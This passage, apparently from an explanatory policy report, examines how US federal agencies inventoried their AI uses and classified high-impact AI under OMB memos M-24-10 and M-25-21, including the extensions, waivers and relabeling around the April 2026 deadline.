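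The officials responsible knew about the IRS's reporting process but had not realized that it covered AI supplied by contractors. Neither the agency's policy nor its requests for entries expressly mentioned contractors or law enforcement. Criminal investigators also worried about revealing sensitive methods to colleagues outside law enforcement. They planned to submit seven more uses.

Many other entries were late. The IRS reported 10 uses in August 2022, but GAO identified another 43 that the agency had started by then and did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The rules may have exempted some of them from the 2022 list. The IRS also began work in November 2022 on a system to identify possible insider threats but did not list it until June 2025.

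Entries were also incomplete. In June 2025, more than a quarter of the 126 active uses had no statement of the expected benefit. The governance team began reviewing the quality of each entry in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. It then accepted partial entries, reasoning that an incomplete record was better than none.

The Agriculture Department's inspector general concluded that it could not verify the department's list of 82 operational uses for 2024 as complete or accurate, because the list relied entirely on self-reporting. The auditors also warned of "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the information technology office's approval.

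The same audit shows that security approval gave the CAIO little help in finding AI. Of the 82 uses that Agriculture's data call found, 73 had gone into operation without this approval, called an Authorization to Operate, and the department's security database did not include them.

The Department of Homeland Security has a mixed record. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the department's inspector general praised it for appointing a CAIO and assessing its component agencies' inventories, but identified 20 areas for improvement. FedScoop later reported that immigration officials had used a high-impact tool in interviews for a year before the public inventory listed it as operational. The department also deleted an entry for a customer service assistant at the Transportation Security Administration without explanation.

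### What caused the growth?

Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that better reporting, more AI use and NASA probably all contributed to the 2025 rise.

The same difficulty applies to 2024, the first year every large agency had a CAIO. M-24-10 required all agencies to appoint one at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. That year OMB also rewrote the inventory instructions and extended them to independent regulators, and office use of generative AI was spreading widely.

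Wider coverage explains little of the rise from 710 to 2,133 entries, because the 20 agencies outside the CFO Act group supplied only 267 entries in 2024. New technology explains much more. GAO reported in July 2025 that total uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 to 1,110 between 2023 and 2024, while generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282. Generative AI accounts for almost half of the net increase at those agencies. Since these tools became widely available only in late 2022, most of the generative AI entries probably describe new uses rather than old ones that agencies had previously missed.

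The IRS figures are similar but cover a longer period. The agency started 84 of its 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025. It listed 43 older uses late, equal to about a third of the total, and a CAIO or governance team could have helped find these. But some of the 43 may have been listed in 2023, before M-24-10, and the official in charge was the Chief Data and Analytics Officer.

NASA's figures suggest that reporting rules can affect how many uses an agency lists far more than having a CAIO does. NASA already had a CAIO when it listed 18 uses, and its list grew to 425 without a large increase in its use of AI. Agriculture has had the same CAIO since 2024, but the inspector general still criticized it.

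CAIOs probably contribute most through the less visible work of asking bureaus what AI they use and explaining what counts as a use case. When that explanation was unclear, the IRS omitted some of its AI uses. No published study has measured how many AI uses CAIOs found that a data call without them would have missed.

Agriculture's response to its audit would give the CAIO a more direct role. The department agreed to add an AI checklist to every information technology purchase by 30 June 2026. The checklist must show that the use is in the inventory, and the CAIO or a delegate will approve or reject the submission. The department also promised to have a process for finding AI in systems that already have security approval by the end of December 2026. These steps could alert the CAIO to new AI before the next annual request, but both could still miss employees' use of free online tools without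 permission.

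## How were risky uses identified, and what was reported about safeguards?

After listing an AI use, an agency must decide whether the use is risky enough to need extra safeguards. M-24-10 had two categories of risky use, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, which M-25-21 merged into one, high-impact AI. The safeguards are compulsory only for uses in these categories.

### How agencies sorted uses under M-24-10

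Agencies first had to review every current and planned use against two definitions. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a particular person or organization, and that decision or action had a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

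Young did not define "a principal basis". The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so a caseworker's interview and a software score could both qualify.

An agency also had to presume that a use was risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The list had 14 purposes under safety and 14 under rights, including controlling electrical grids, identifying criminal suspects, assessing asylum seekers, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud.

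Only the CAIO could then remove the use from the category, by determining that it met neither definition. The CAIO needed a documented risk assessment of that system in its setting and had to report the determination to OMB within 30 days. The CAIO also had to keep a central record of determinations and reassess them when circumstances changed significantly. Each year the agency had to certify that its determinations were still valid and publish a summary of each with its justification.

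These checks covered only listed uses, which were presumed risky. For other uses, M-24-10 did not name an official who had to approve the conclusion that the use was harmless.

### The safeguards and the ways around them

Every risky use needed nine minimum practices, and rights-impacting uses needed six more.

- **Before use:** assess the AI's purpose, benefits, risks and data; test it in real-world conditions; have someone who did not develop it evaluate it.
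- **During use:** monitor performance; review the risks at least yearly; reduce new risks; train operators; provide human oversight of significant decisions; give the public notice in plain language.
- **For rights-impacting uses only:** assess and reduce discrimination; consult affected communities; keep monitoring for discrimination; notify people of adverse decisions; offer human review; let people opt out where practicable.

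Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put these practices in place. After that, they had to stop using any risky AI that did not comply, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

OMB could grant an agency a non-renewable extension of up to one year. The agency had to apply by 15 October 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and set out a plan for complying.

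The CAIO could grant a waiver, with no fixed end date, that excused a use from one or more practices. To do so, the CAIO had to find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, and the agency had to certify and publish waivers in the same way as determinations.

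### What agencies reported in 2024

In mid-December 2024, agencies reported 227 risky uses, about 13% of the inventory. Veterans Affairs had 145 of them, and MeriTalk's Cate Burgan reported that Homeland Security came second with 34. By late January 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 351. The Justice Department's late submission included 124 risky uses, matching the increase, so the higher total is not evidence that other agencies had reconsidered their labels.

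The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) states that 206 of these 227 uses received extensions to the December deadline. Agencies most often wanted more time to conduct independent evaluations, reduce emerging risks and complete impact assessments. When deciding whether to grant an extension, OMB considered the agency's reasons, its plan and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government work.

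Martorana wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", but the extensions covered nine in ten risky uses. She also reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of risky uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out.

These figures are compatible with the number of extensions, because a use that lacked even one practice needed an extension. Agencies had also applied for extensions by mid-October, so they could have finished some assessments by December. But the percentages came from the agencies' own answers and did not measure the quality of the work. They date from 16 December, before Justice had filed, so they presumably leave out its 124 uses, many of which are likely to be in law enforcement.

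Vought replaced M-24-10 before a full one-year extension could expire and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. An agency with an extension could therefore have run a risky system for two years after M-24-10 was issued with some safeguards still missing.

### Was the "principal basis" test new?

The Biden administration's memo M-24-10 already used the phrase "a principal basis" in its definitions and in its instructions for reviewing each use. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) also attributes the phrase to that memo. Brookings is therefore partly wrong to describe the 2025 change as a move from uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes to uses that are "the principal basis" for them. FedScoop's report that the high-impact category changed the criteria is partly wrong for the same reason.

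M-25-21 changed the wording of the list so that a listed purpose is presumed high-impact only when the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action.

| Matter | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Test in the definition | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action; for safety, also output that directly produces an action | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
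| When a listed purpose is presumed risky | AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Evidence for a determination | Documented risk assessment | Written documentation |
| Minimum practices | 9, plus 6 for rights-impacting uses | 7 |
| Pilots | Exempt only for controlled testing | Exempt if limited in scale and duration, certified by the CAIO and given safeguards where practicable |
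| Extensions | Up to one year | None |

The new wording is somewhat circular, because the presumption applies only after an agency concludes that the AI is a principal basis, which is often the point in dispute. Read literally, the rule would let an agency leave a merely influential tool unlabeled without making a determination. In practice, agencies seem to have treated the list as a list of purposes and then argued in their determinations about whether the AI was a principal basis.

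M-25-21 is also less clear about reporting. CAIOs must give determinations to OMB "upon request", but a table at the end of the memorandum lists determinations among what agencies report every year. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination and waiver, with its justification, as far as law and policy allow.

Vought also shortened the list, dropping election systems, almost all the education uses, tenant screening and emotion detection, among others. The seven remaining practices are testing before deployment, an impact assessment that includes independent review, monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. Agencies no longer have to notify people of adverse AI decisions or offer an opt-out. They must still consider unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment, but they no longer have to test for disparities between demographic groups.

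Friedler and Selbst nevertheless find the continuity between the two memoranda more striking than the cuts. Friedler contributed to the first memorandum while working at the White House, so she is well informed but not neutral. She has also criticized the phrase "principal basis", which both memoranda use. She told FedScoop that it is often hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, because risky systems usually inform a person who then decides. She thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

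Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a search engine that finds one document in a case file. The "significantly influence" wording in M-24-10's list was a compromise between the two. It covered influential tools by default and required the CAIO to justify any exception.

### An example: software that evaluates job applicants

Suppose an agency receives 400 applications for a job. Software scores each résumé against the job's requirements, and a personnel specialist reads the 30 applications with the highest scores.

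Under M-24-10, the tool was presumed rights-impacting because pre-employment screening was on the memo's list and the scores significantly influenced who got the job. The CAIO could hardly have determined otherwise, because the score was the main reason, and perhaps the only one, for rejecting the 370 applicants whose files nobody read. The agency would have had to follow all 15 practices, including testing for disparities between demographic groups and notifying people the tool had helped to reject.

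If the specialist had instead read all 400 files and recorded independent reasons, the CAIO could have determined in 2024 that the scores were not a principal basis.

M-25-21 still lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs, and a screening tool would probably be classified the same way under both versions of the policy. But the Chief AI Officer no longer has to make that determination, and a high-impact tool has to follow only seven practices.

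The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, gave its own reading in August 2026. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies to look at what actually supplies the justification for a decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work, OPM considers that the output is generally not a principal basis. On this view, software that screens résumés, recommends candidates or even ranks them is typically not high-impact, provided that:

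- the official reviews the whole application package as well as the AI's summary;
- the official justifies the decision from the underlying record and would reach the same result from the source documents;
- each score can be traced to the agency's rating plan and the applicant's own answers.

OPM tells agencies to treat a use as high-impact if officials "ratify AI outputs without independent review". The tool that led to 370 applications being rejected unread would therefore need the safeguards. However, OPM lets officials check "in summary form" how a score was derived, so it is somewhat unclear how closely they must look at each application.

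OPM consulted OMB in developing its guidance, but the views are OPM's own, and each agency must still make and document its own determination. OPM also supplied model wording for determinations and waivers. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* explains that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard while federal hiring took 87 days on average.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he objected that a tool could have a large effect on who gets hired without being subject to the safeguards. He called the treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example".

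OPM's conditions are strict, and an agency that met them would have a reasonable case, but it is hard to know whether an agency meets them. Reading every file in full takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so busy staff will be tempted to rely on the summary. Agencies could detect this by monitoring how officials use the tool, but M-25-21 requires ongoing monitoring only for high-impact uses. OPM partly fills this gap by asking for sampling and quality checks. In its model wording, it also tells agencies to revisit a determination if an audit shows that the human review is not working.

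At least one agency, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in the Department of Homeland Security, had already classified an AI résumé-screening tool as high-impact. ICE began using the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July, before OPM issued its memo.

### What agencies reported in 2025

The 2025 inventory contained 445 high-impact uses, up from 351 risky uses the year before, although their share of all entries fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Agencies placed another 110 entries in a new category for uses presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified these determinations by saying the AI was not a principal basis, a definition she called "extremely narrow".

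Brookings compared the risk labels on the uses it could match across the two years, since totals cannot show whether agencies relabeled the same systems. Of the matched uses marked as risky in 2024, 175 kept a risk label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement tools, such as machine learning that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. More than half of the 32 lost the label because the AI was not a principal basis for a decision or action.

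The definition alone cannot explain those downgrades, because the same test applied in 2024. Agencies may have reconsidered, different officials may have made the decision, or the narrower presumption may have made it easier to drop the label. The matched uses are also incomplete, covering only 207 of the 351 risky uses on the 2024 list.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. A use was counted if even one answer was missing, so this does not mean that 85% lacked the safeguards themselves. Agencies also had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, about nine weeks before the safeguards were due in April. The figure is also not comparable with the 80% for impact assessments in 2024, which measured a single practice.

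FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported that the FBI had nine high-impact AI uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments.

### Relabeling around the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to have the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses by 3 April 2026 or stop those uses. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their updated inventories.

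| Agency | Change or explanation | What the updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Said it had complied; moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | Safeguard fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in development; independent review not complete |
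| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired; no appeal information for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Said it was still confirming the status of its uses | A records system no longer high-impact; one deployed use not fully compliant |
| Energy | Did not comment | Two Microsoft Copilot uses no longer high-impact |

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates. Anex-Ries found it "pretty concerning" that agencies were still struggling, because they had known about similar requirements since March 2024.

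Some of the changes look reasonable. A general office assistant such as Copilot is unlikely to be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so Energy may have been too cautious the first time. And OMB intended agencies to retire systems that cannot meet its requirements. But relabeling a system or listing it at an earlier stage of development also removes the obligation to meet them, and outsiders can judge the change only if the agency explains it.

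Agencies rarely used waivers, which were designed to excuse a use openly. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, where the CAIO had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The inventory listed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, updated its list in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department explained one downgrade by saying that a visa database that uses facial recognition worked as an advanced search function and was not a principal basis for any decision. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading its mobile identity tool for travelers and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy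 & Technology, called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set".

ICE moved its license plate analysis tool back to the pilot stage, although the department had reported it as operational since September 2025. It also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The inventory did not explain the change in stage. A pilot can be exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration and the CAIO has certified it. ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending.

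By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine", a screening tool, gained the high-impact label and details of its safeguards, though the department marked the appeal process as not applicable. Bowman disagreed with that marking because the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from traveling.

Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication. It had been through a partial shutdown of more than 50 days by the April deadline, which may explain some of the delay. Anex-Ries wanted to know what had happened between April and July to the high-impact uses that had no published safeguards, since OMB's rule required agencies to stop using any that did not comply.
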